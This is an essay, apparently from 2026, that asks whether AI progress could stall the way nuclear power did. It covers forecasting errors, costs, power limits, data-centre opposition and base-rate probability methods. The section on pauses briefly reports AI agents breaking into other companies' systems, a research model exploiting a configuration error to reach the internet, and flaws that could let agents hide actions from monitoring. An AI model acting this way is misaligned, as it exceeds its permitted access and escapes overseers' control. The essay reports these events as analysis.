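Predictions that AI is about to slow down can also fail. Commentators have announced or suggested a stall at least four times since 2020, and each time AI systems improved a great deal over the following year.

In June 2020 Cross wrote that AI was running into limits and that an "autumnal breeze" was picking up, though he thought another full AI winter unlikely. He argued that without another breakthrough, chatbots would produce only a shallow appearance of understanding. That same month OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a short description. In November DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. But Cross was right that companies were finding AI hard to use.

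In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March. GPT-4 still made things up, a problem Marcus had criticized in earlier models, but progress had not stopped.

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company had hoped, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. By the end of 2025 the best score on FrontierMath had risen from 2 percent to 40.7 percent, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55 to 80.9 percent. The reports may still have been right that training ever bigger models was bringing smaller gains. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which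 was released in February 2025. Much of the later progress came from training models to reason at length before answering.

The fourth alarm followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed many users. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) describes how talk of a bubble then spread, partly because of an MIT study reporting that 95 percent of organisations saw no measurable return on their AI spending. But Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, which combines many tests into one score per model, shows the best score rising from 150 for GPT-5 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro seven months later. That is about 15 points a year, the same as the current growth rate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. AI systems won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, but none solved the hardest problem. In July 2026, several got full marks.

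Even people who follow AI closely can mistake a pause between releases for a slowdown. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster who had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025 writes that they now expect it to be considerably faster.

Four false alarms out of four is a small sample. If half of all such announcements were correct, four in a row would still be false one time in sixteen. These four come from a single period of rapid growth, and earlier warnings were sometimes right. In 1984 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned that enthusiasm for expert systems would end in an AI winter, and it did within a few years. A winter also followed Lighthill's review, though the review helped to cause the one in Britain.

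### Do the errors run in opposite directions?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predict. If he is right, forecasts of test scores should tend to be too low and forecasts of practical use too high. The forecasts above roughly fit this pattern:

| Source of forecast | Test scores | Use, money and public attention |
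|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 and 2025 | 5 too low | none |
| AI Digest survey | 4 too low, 1 too high | revenue too low, public concern too high |
| *AI 2027* | 1 too high | revenue too low; OpenAI's valuation and AI's effect on research speed too high |
| Driverless cars and radiology | none | 2 too high |

Nine of the 11 forecasts of test scores were too low, and five of the seven other forecasts were too high. If the forecasts were independent and chosen at random, and the kind of forecast made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the expected direction would occur about 4 percent of the time. Without RE-Bench and FrontierMath, where the forecasts were almost exact, the figure is about 7 percent.

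Both figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. The forecasts are not a random sample, and many of them depend on the same few years of progress. The table also combines several companies' promises about driverless cars into one forecast and leaves out *AI 2027*'s predictions for time horizons, which were on pace or behind depending on the version of the project's model.

The two columns also reflect different kinds of forecaster. Most of the low forecasts of test scores came from people answering surveys, who had no product to sell. The predictions about driverless cars came from companies developing them, which tend to be optimistic about their own products. A fairer comparison uses the same people for both kinds of forecast, and those results are mixed. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters underestimated most test scores, but revenue even more. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic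 and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about SWE-bench and slightly too pessimistic about revenue.

Revenue is the clearest exception to Patel's rule. Part of the survey's error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But tripling was the high end of what many respondents expected, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Customers were buying AI much faster than optimistic forecasters had predicted, although sales do not measure how much they gained from it.

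Predictions about practical use were most wrong where a product had to be very reliable and institutions had to change, as with driverless cars and radiology. But these are only two cases, and none of the predictions is ten years past its target date yet. Whether AI fizzles depends mostly on its effect on the whole economy, and most forecasts of that effect are for dates still in the future. For example, the accounting firm PwC predicted that AI would add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, a prediction that Cross called implausible in 2020.

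## Could AI stall for the reasons nuclear power did?

Nuclear power stalled after the technology already worked. Utilities stopped ordering reactors because they cost too much, took too long to build and supplied electricity that few utilities still needed. Much of the talk about an AI fizzle is instead about whether the best AI systems will keep improving. Fusion is a better precedent for a failure of the technology itself.

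The nuclear comparison is most useful for thinking about a stall in deployment. It also has some bearing on a stall in capabilities, because each new generation of AI needs money, electricity and very large data centers. When money and public support for nuclear power ran short, utilities could keep running the reactors they had. An AI developer in the same position could keep selling its existing models but might be unable to train better ones.

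| Cause of the nuclear stall | Counterpart in AI | How close is the parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs rose as the industry grew | The same performance gets cheaper, but the best systems cost more to train | Not close |
| Demand grew more slowly than planned | Developers are building for very fast growth | Fairly close |
| Reactors took ten years or more to build | Software takes months, data centres two or three years | Close only for data centres |
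| Capital was scarce and expensive | The money needed for training multiplies every year | Fairly close |
| Accidents, opposition and changing rules | Security incidents, pauses and votes against data centres | Closest |

### Cost

American reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them, while the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. In March 2025 Epoch AI compared what developers charged for models that reached the same score on a test. The price per token (a word or part of a word) fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) looked at the cost of running a whole test and found a smaller fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

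The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what customers pay. Models that reason before answering produce many more tokens per question, so the price of a token can fall faster than the price of an answer. But even if prices fall fivefold each year, a job that costs $100 today would cost 80 cents in three years. The Centre for Future Generations cites an OpenAI employee's claim that model prices once fell by 99 percent in 18 months, a decline that took solar panels almost 40 years.

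In three of the four standard American reactor designs, the first plant was the cheapest, whereas the first AI system to reach a given level of performance is usually the most expensive. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a test made of visual puzzles, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for less than $12 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

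The best AI systems have become more expensive to produce. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued, using METR's data, that AI agents cost more per hour of work as their tasks get longer. He found that some cost at least as much as a human programmer when working at the limit of their abilities. His evidence covers only a few models, and prices for the same work have probably fallen since.

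If both trends continue, developers could become unable to afford the next generation of models while everyone else gets the current one very cheaply. AI capabilities would then stall while deployment continued. Nuclear power had no equivalent, because even old reactor designs became more expensive each year.

Cheap AI can still be expensive to use if people have to check its work. Aaronson and Barak raise the possibility that people will remain more reliable than AI in most jobs, and lower prices wouldn't fix that. Suppose an AI system reviews a contract for $1, and a lawyer then spends $100 worth of time checking the result. If the price of the AI falls tenfold, the total cost falls only from $101 to $100.10. Saving much more would require a system reliable enough that the lawyer can check less, so the cost per completed task matters more than the price per token.

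### Building ahead of demand

American utilities in the early 1970s planned for demand to grow by 7.1 percent a year, but it grew by 2.6 percent. A utility that built for the higher rate over ten years would have had 54 percent more supply than it needed.

Data centres take much less time to build, but that limits this mistake less than one might think, because AI companies expect much faster growth. If a developer builds for demand that doubles every year, and demand grows by only 50 percent a year, it will have 78 percent too much capacity after two years.

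The more important difference is how long the surplus lasts. If construction stops and demand for computing keeps growing by 50 percent a year, customers will use up the extra capacity in about 17 months, whereas the utility, with demand growing by 2.6 percent a year, would have to wait almost 17 years. AI builders are fairly safe from a moderate disappointment but not from a severe one. If demand grew by only 10 percent a year, they would have more than three times the capacity they needed, and the surplus would last over twelve years. Most of the chips would be obsolete long before then, while a reactor can run for decades.

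Requests for electricity already look a little like the reactor orders of the 1970s, about half of which never became operating plants. In Texas, large users waiting to connect to the grid have requested 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (2026) reports that the chair of the state's utility commission expects that much of this demand will never materialise. State law now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests.

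The grid operator, ERCOT, has begun to sort the serious projects from the others. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT conditionally placed 66.4 GW in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a tier for further study, and excluded 302.2 GW from its first group study. The top tier is 13 percent of the total, so the full queue is a poor guide to how fast AI will grow.

### Size and speed

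Mistakes in AI models are much faster and cheaper to correct than mistakes in reactors were, which is one of the best reasons to doubt that AI will repeat the history of nuclear power. A developer can copy a finished model onto thousands of computers in days and replace it within months. Changes to a half-built reactor were slow and expensive, and engineers had to repeat them at every other site with the same fault.

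Corrections don't always reach users quickly, though. OpenAI recently found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the root cause had been fixed in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but nobody had released a new version. Copying a model also copies its faults, so if a popular model has a dangerous weakness, every customer has it on the same day.

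AI systems are trained and run in data centres, which are large construction projects. One of the best known is a campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Work began there in mid-2024. By 10 September 2026, six of its eight buildings were ready, with a capacity of 618 megawatts by Epoch AI's conversion. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, but Kern notes that Oracle, which runs the campus, has not confirmed that date.

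The whole project took less than two and a half years, about a quarter as long as many American reactors. Its owners could also start using each building when it was ready, whereas a reactor produces no power until it is finished. And a data centre contains rows of identical equipment that factories make in bulk, so less of the work on site has to wait for another crew to finish.

Larger projects will probably take longer. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing power would slow because bigger sites need more time for planning, power supply and construction. Investors then have to commit money further in advance, when they know less about demand. That would put AI somewhat closer to the position of the utilities that built nuclear plants.

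### Power, chips, memory and data

Fuel never limited the growth of nuclear power, but AI depends on several inputs that are hard to expand quickly. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each input would allow by 2030. The last column below shows how long it would take to reach that size, starting from GPT-4, if training compute (the amount of computation in a training run) grew fivefold every year.

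| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, compared with GPT-4 | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 10,000 times | 5.7 |
| Chip production | 50,000 times | 6.7 |
| Training data | 80,000 times | 7.0 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 1,000,000 times | 8.6 |

These are central estimates with very wide ranges. At fivefold growth, it would take 1.3 years to get from the power limit to the training data limit, so solving the power problem alone would not allow that growth to continue for long.

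Power is still the limit people notice first. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training runs would each draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects all data centres together to use 11.8 percent of American electricity by then (range 9.5 to 15.3 percent), according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026). Some companies build their own power plants to avoid waiting for the grid. Kern describes a Chevron plant for Microsoft that has no grid connection.

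AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. Memory became so scarce in late 2025 that one of them, Micron, announced it would stop selling to consumers in order to supply larger customers. New memory factories take several years to build, so a shortage can limit growth even when there is enough money and electricity.

Epoch AI has estimated that developers will use up the stock of public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Developers can get around this limit partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and learns from the ones that succeed. This method produced much of the progress since late 2024.

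Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027 is largely about reinforcement learning. Developers began with so little of it that they could increase it enormously at little extra cost. In October 2025 he estimated that it had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would make the total cost about a million times as large, which nobody can pay. He also found that reinforcement learning needs far more extra computation than earlier methods to produce the same improvement. On this view, the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 came partly from a cheap increase in reinforcement learning that developers can't repeat.

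Ord's argument is persuasive about one source of progress, and it supports expecting slower gains from known methods. It's much weaker as a prediction about methods that nobody has tried. Developers found reinforcement learning just as the gains from larger models seemed to be shrinking, and they may find another method. They also now use AI to help with the research.

### What three more years of growth would require

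Suppose a training run today uses all 618 megawatts of the six Abilene buildings for four months and costs $2 billion in computing. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run in three years will need 125 times as much compute.

Better chips reduce the money and power needed. Epoch AI's past estimates suggest that computation per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year and computation per unit of energy by about 40 percent. Over three years, these gains compound to factors of 2.2 and 2.7. If these trends continue, the new run, with 125 times as much computation, will need about 57 times as much money (125 / 2.2) and 46 times as much power (125 / 2.7).

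| Growth in training compute | Increase over three years | Cost of the run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 27 times | $25 billion | 6 GW |
| Fivefold a year | 125 times | $114 billion | 28 GW |

The fivefold case would need about 28 GW, almost a third of the record peak demand on the Texas grid and far above the 4 to 16 GW that Epoch AI and its partner expected for the largest training runs of 2030. Training for eight months instead of four would halve this to 14 GW, but that is still a huge amount of power, and the cost would stay the same.

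Raising the money would be just as hard. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest in history and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Even that would not pay for the single run in the fivefold case. The price of a run also holds only if somebody else has built the data centre. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of an AI data centre at $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt, so 28 GW would cost $1.4 to $1.7 trillion.

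Three more years of fivefold annual growth therefore seem unlikely from this starting point, while threefold growth seems expensive but possible. This conclusion depends on the first run being this large. If today's largest runs use only a fifth of the Abilene buildings, developers could keep up the fivefold rate for a little over a year longer.

Slower growth in computation would not necessarily stall AI capabilities. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard falls about threefold a year. If that continued for three years while the computation used also grew threefold a year, the combined effect would equal using 729 times as much computation with today's methods. However, the two trends may be linked. In another paper from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured efficiency gains appear only in very large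 models. If developers stop making their training runs larger, they could lose some of those gains.

### Accidents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI accidents with nuclear power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the comparison with nuclear weapons fits only military AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors. A reactor accident does its damage locally, so a country that is careless about reactor safety suffers most of the harm itself. Backlash against accidents severely limited nuclear power in many countries.

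Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to argue that competition doesn't have to make everyone neglect safety. They expect any AI arms races to be specific to particular sectors, and they want rules written for those sectors. They think companies and countries have raced to develop models but not to use them recklessly. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argues against restricting what companies can release and for making society more resilient to harm.

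The argument depends on damage staying local, which it did not in the main AI accidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. A company in another country that is attacked by an American developer's agents lacks the influence of people living near a dangerous reactor, who can usually vote for politicians who will close it.

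The prediction of a backlash may still be right. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, but it led to stricter rules and made investors more afraid to fund reactors. An AI accident that killed no one could have a similar effect.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

So far, pauses after AI accidents have been much shorter than those after nuclear accidents. American regulators stopped issuing reactor operating licences for ten months after Three Mile Island. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It had groups of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

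OpenAI also postponed going public, saying in September that it would not do so in 2026 while its safety work continued (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). On 22 October, after training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research have not verified this.

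The laboratories have also begun to ask for limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*.

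Anthropic's delay is only a partial stop. UA.News reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens already moved. Outsiders also can't check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company released two new models on 9 November. It accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

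Amodei also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. If a developer would otherwise finish a new generation every six months, and the rule delayed each one by 90 days, each generation would take about nine months and four years of progress would take six years. This is close to the largest effect a fixed wait could have, since people could continue much of the research without the newest model. A two-year delay would disappoint investors, but it is much shorter than the decades that a fizzle requires.

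However, rules can become stricter over time, as those for reactors did in the 1970s. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposal would let a qualified agency extend the wait. It also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that the plan gives enormous power to a regulator nobody controls and lets the largest companies write the rules.

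A pause also costs an AI developer less than it cost a utility. When construction of a reactor stopped, the owner still paid interest on an asset that earned nothing. Anthropic can use its computers to serve customers during the delay. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement, but index funds were buying them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Opposition to data centres

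Local opposition to data centres resembles the campaigns against reactor sites. By mid-November 2026, American voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured limits (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). In an August poll by the news site Heatmap, 75 percent of people opposed data centres in their community, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

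That article's headline exaggerates when it says that all ten states with measures on the November ballot voted to ban data centres. The votes were local, and the article itself counts at least six places that specifically voted for a ban. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes many of the measures as limited, for example to projects above 25 megawatts or to a period of 180 days. Still, a town with a 25-megawatt limit could not host anything like the six completed buildings in Abilene, which have about 25 times that capacity.

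Maine's legislature voted in April to stop permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). In September, Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, voted to pause new applications, as DCD reported alongside its article *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

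Texas went further, but its halt is hard to interpret. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to join the grid, and ERCOT stopped approving new connections for sites of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before the audit was complete. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause, so a company could get permission to build a data centre without being able to connect it to the grid.

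ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and regulators will discuss them a week later. A change of governor on 19 January adds to the uncertainty. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

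Most of these campaigns are about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and few are about what AI systems do. Developers can respond by paying for their own power or building elsewhere, and a town that refuses a data centre can still use AI that runs in another state. Local refusal did more damage to nuclear power, because electricity is expensive to send over very long distances. Many local bans would raise the price of computing, but they would probably slow AI rather than stop it.

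### Would competition prevent a lasting halt?

A country that stopped building reactors in the 1980s lost little to countries that continued. It could burn coal or gas instead, and French reactors did not take customers from American utilities. An AI developer that stops alone can fall behind within months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its next one.

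Huamani and Chan list competition with China, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Since then, Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety laws more likely, according to The Business Times. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

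The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China for an international slowdown. It argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Both sides of this disagreement therefore accept that one country cannot stop for long while its rivals continue.

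An agreement would be easier to enforce for AI than for many technologies. At least for now, the largest training runs require huge numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make, in buildings that satellites can see. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to limit such runs, they could probably detect most large violations. Detection would get harder every year as costs fell, because smaller and less visible sites could do the same work. Aaronson and Barak also warn that, unlike a nuclear weapon, a dangerous AI might not require exotic materials.

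Competition therefore makes a lasting halt in AI development less likely than the halt in reactor orders, unless an accident frightens both governments enough to cooperate. It does much less to prevent a stall in deployment. It didn't take a ban to make American utilities stop buying reactors, and customers could likewise decline to buy AI however hard its developers compete. A software company that refuses to use AI may lose its customers to one that does, but a court, school or public hospital faces much less of that pressure and could refuse for decades.

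## How is a base rate turned into a probability for AI?

The causes of the nuclear stall suggest how AI could fizzle, but not how likely that is. To estimate the probability, a forecaster can start with a base rate and adjust it for what is known about AI. The example below starts from the record of AI winters. It illustrates the method but is not a forecast, because several of its inputs are little better than guesses.

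### From two winters to a probability

AI had two winters in the 70 years from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to 2026. The simplest estimate of the chance that a winter starts in a given year is 2 in 70, or 2.9 percent. But this method can mislead when events are rare. Someone who used it in 1970, before the first winter, would have put the chance at zero.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this in the eighteenth century. His rule of succession assumes that the event has the same chance every year, but that nobody knows what the chance is. Before looking at the record, the forecaster treats every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally probable. This starting belief is a uniform prior. If the event then happens in s years out of n, its chance in the following year is:

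(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding two years to the record, one with the event and one without. For AI winters, s is 2 and n is 70, so the chance of a winter starting next year is 3/72, or 4.2 percent.

For a ten-year forecast, it is easier to work out the chance that no winter starts. In the first year this is 69/72. If that year passes without a winter, the record is a year longer, and the chance for the second year is 70/73. Multiplying ten such fractions gives:

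69/72 × 70/73 × … × 78/81 = (69 × 70 × 71) / (79 × 80 × 81) ≈ 0.67

The chance of at least one winter in ten years is therefore about 33 percent, but this depends on what counts as a winter. Counting only one past winter would give 23 percent, and counting three would give 42 percent.

A winter leads to a fizzle only if AI does not recover for decades. Neither of the first two winters was permanent, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 1 in 4, that the next one will be permanent. Multiplying the 33 percent chance of a winter by a quarter gives a fizzle probability of about 8 percent. *The Economist* estimates that six in ten technologies that enter the trough of disillusionment never recover. Using that figure instead of a quarter gives about 20 percent.

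| How the forecaster judges whether a winter is permanent | Chance that it is | Probability of a fizzle |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI winters, neither permanent | 25% | 8% |
| *The Economist*'s estimate for technologies in the trough | 60% | 20% |
| Two AI winters, both counted as part of a fizzle | 75% | 25% |

The choice of reference class alone changes the answer by a factor of more than two. Even the same two cases can give very different results, as the last row shows, because a forecaster could reasonably count both winters as part of the long fizzle that followed the predictions of 1957.

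All three figures leave out some ways AI progress could fizzle. Funding could stay high while customers find few uses for AI, or the decisive winter could start after 2036.

### Adjusting for evidence

The next step is to adjust the probability for evidence about AI today, which is easiest to do with odds. A 20 percent chance of a fizzle means odds of 1 to 4. Suppose some evidence is three times as likely if AI does not fizzle as if it does. This likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 1 to 12, which is 1 chance in 13, or about 8 percent. The same evidence would move a forecaster who started at 8 percent to about 3 percent.

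To choose a likelihood ratio, the forecaster estimates how probable the evidence would be in each kind of future. One recent piece of evidence comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The employees probably overestimate the effect, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argues that their bias would explain the increase only if it was also growing. It also takes into account that Anthropic's Mythos model was ahead of the company's long-term trend.

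This is good evidence that AI was improving in early 2026, but weaker evidence about whether it will fizzle. AI could make programmers much faster and still disappoint if research later stalls or most other work proves harder to automate. The more likely such a survey result would be even if AI fizzles, the less it should lower the probability of a fizzle. Suppose the result has a 60 percent chance if AI does not fizzle and a 30 percent chance if it does. The ratio is 2, so a 20 percent probability of a fizzle falls to 11 percent. If the result instead has a 50 percent chance when AI fizzles, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability falls only to 17 percent.

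A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. If scores rise on a mathematics test, a programming test and a science test, the forecaster might give each result a likelihood ratio of 3 against a fizzle. Multiplying them gives 27, which would cut a 20 percent probability of a fizzle to 0.9 percent. But if one new training method raised all three scores, the second and third results were likely given the first, and the combined ratio could be close to 3. For each new piece of evidence, the forecaster should ask how surprising it is given the evidence already counted.

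A forecaster can count the same evidence twice by using it first to choose the base rate and then to adjust it. This happens if they choose the six-in-ten figure because users are disappointed with AI, then treat that disappointment as new evidence of a fizzle.

### Restarting the count in 2012

Some people would object that AI before 2012 was a different field. That year a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the present boom began. AI has had no winter in the 14 years since. If the count starts there, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 16 chance of a winter next year, and the chance of avoiding one for ten years is:

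15/16 × 16/17 × … × 24/25 = 15/25 = 0.6

Removing both winters from the record raises the estimated chance of another from 33 percent to 40 percent.

This happens because 14 years of data are too few to outweigh the uniform prior. Before any data, that prior gives a 50 percent chance of a winter in the first year and a 91 percent chance of at least one in the first ten years. Fourteen years without a winter reduce the ten-year figure only to 40 percent.

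The probability depends on the choice of prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, is equivalent to adding half a year with an AI winter and half a year without one to the record.

| Start of the count | Record | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2 winters in 70 years | 33% | 29% |
| 2012 | 0 winters in 14 years | 40% | 23% |

The two priors give similar probabilities with 70 years of data, but differ by 17 percentage points with 14 years. Restarting the count makes a winter more likely under one prior and less likely under the other.

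### Davidson's semi-informative priors

One solution is to choose a prior that reflects what people know about similar cases. Davidson (2021) developed this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much researchers had put into AI and that they had not yet built AGI.

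Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years without AGI up to 2020, gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule also implies a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of research, which hardly anyone would believe about an ambitious project. The prediction also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The rule gives a 91 percent chance of AGI in the first ten years with yearly trials, but 99 percent with monthly trials.

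His alternative replaces the 50 percent with a first-trial probability that the forecaster chooses. If this is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is:

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v controls how quickly failures lower the forecaster's probability of success. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gives an even chance of success within 299 trials.

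A forecaster could also start the count in 2012 and include the earlier AI winters only through the prior, by setting the first-trial probability at 1 in 35, the average yearly rate of winters since 1956. With v equal to 1, the chance of a winter in the next ten years is then 17 percent instead of 40 percent.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose a first-trial probability for AGI, with a trial being one year of research:

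| Reference class | First-trial probability | His view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
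| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least informative |

The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. He lowered his conservative estimate because the list leaves out failures. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and described all the supporting arguments as fairly weak.

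He then considered whether years were the right unit to count. If researchers drive progress, years with more researchers should count for more. In one version, a trial is therefore a 1 percent increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. In another, it is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a system. Both inputs were growing quickly, which meant many more trials would take place by 2036.

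| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with the count starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are probabilities of AGI by 2036. Davidson combined the three versions, gave a 10 percent initial weight to AGI being impossible, and got a central estimate of 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. His central estimate for 2100 was 20 percent. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell to 4.6 percent.

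The remaining probability includes outcomes other than a fizzle, such as AI transforming the economy without matching people at virtually every cognitive task, or AGI arriving in 2040. Davidson deliberately left out of the model how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. He meant the result as a prior, which a forecaster today would have to adjust for several years of rapid progress. Some of the inputs are also out of date. His central estimate assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2036, a level developers have already passed.

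The more lasting result is that decades of failure only slightly lower a probability that was already low. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, 64 years without AGI reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 1,064. Someone who gives AGI much less than a 5 percent chance by 2036 on this kind of evidence must have expected from the start that it would take centuries, because the long wait since 1956 can't justify such a low figure by itself.

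A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the method useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The forecaster can partly avoid this problem by choosing a probability for the first 50 or 100 years and working backwards to the first trial. The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is harder to defend, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its early probabilities were much lower, but after about 50 years the two models agreed within a factor of two. He suggested testing whether his method would have worked for technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but did not do this himself.

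### Multiplying conditions

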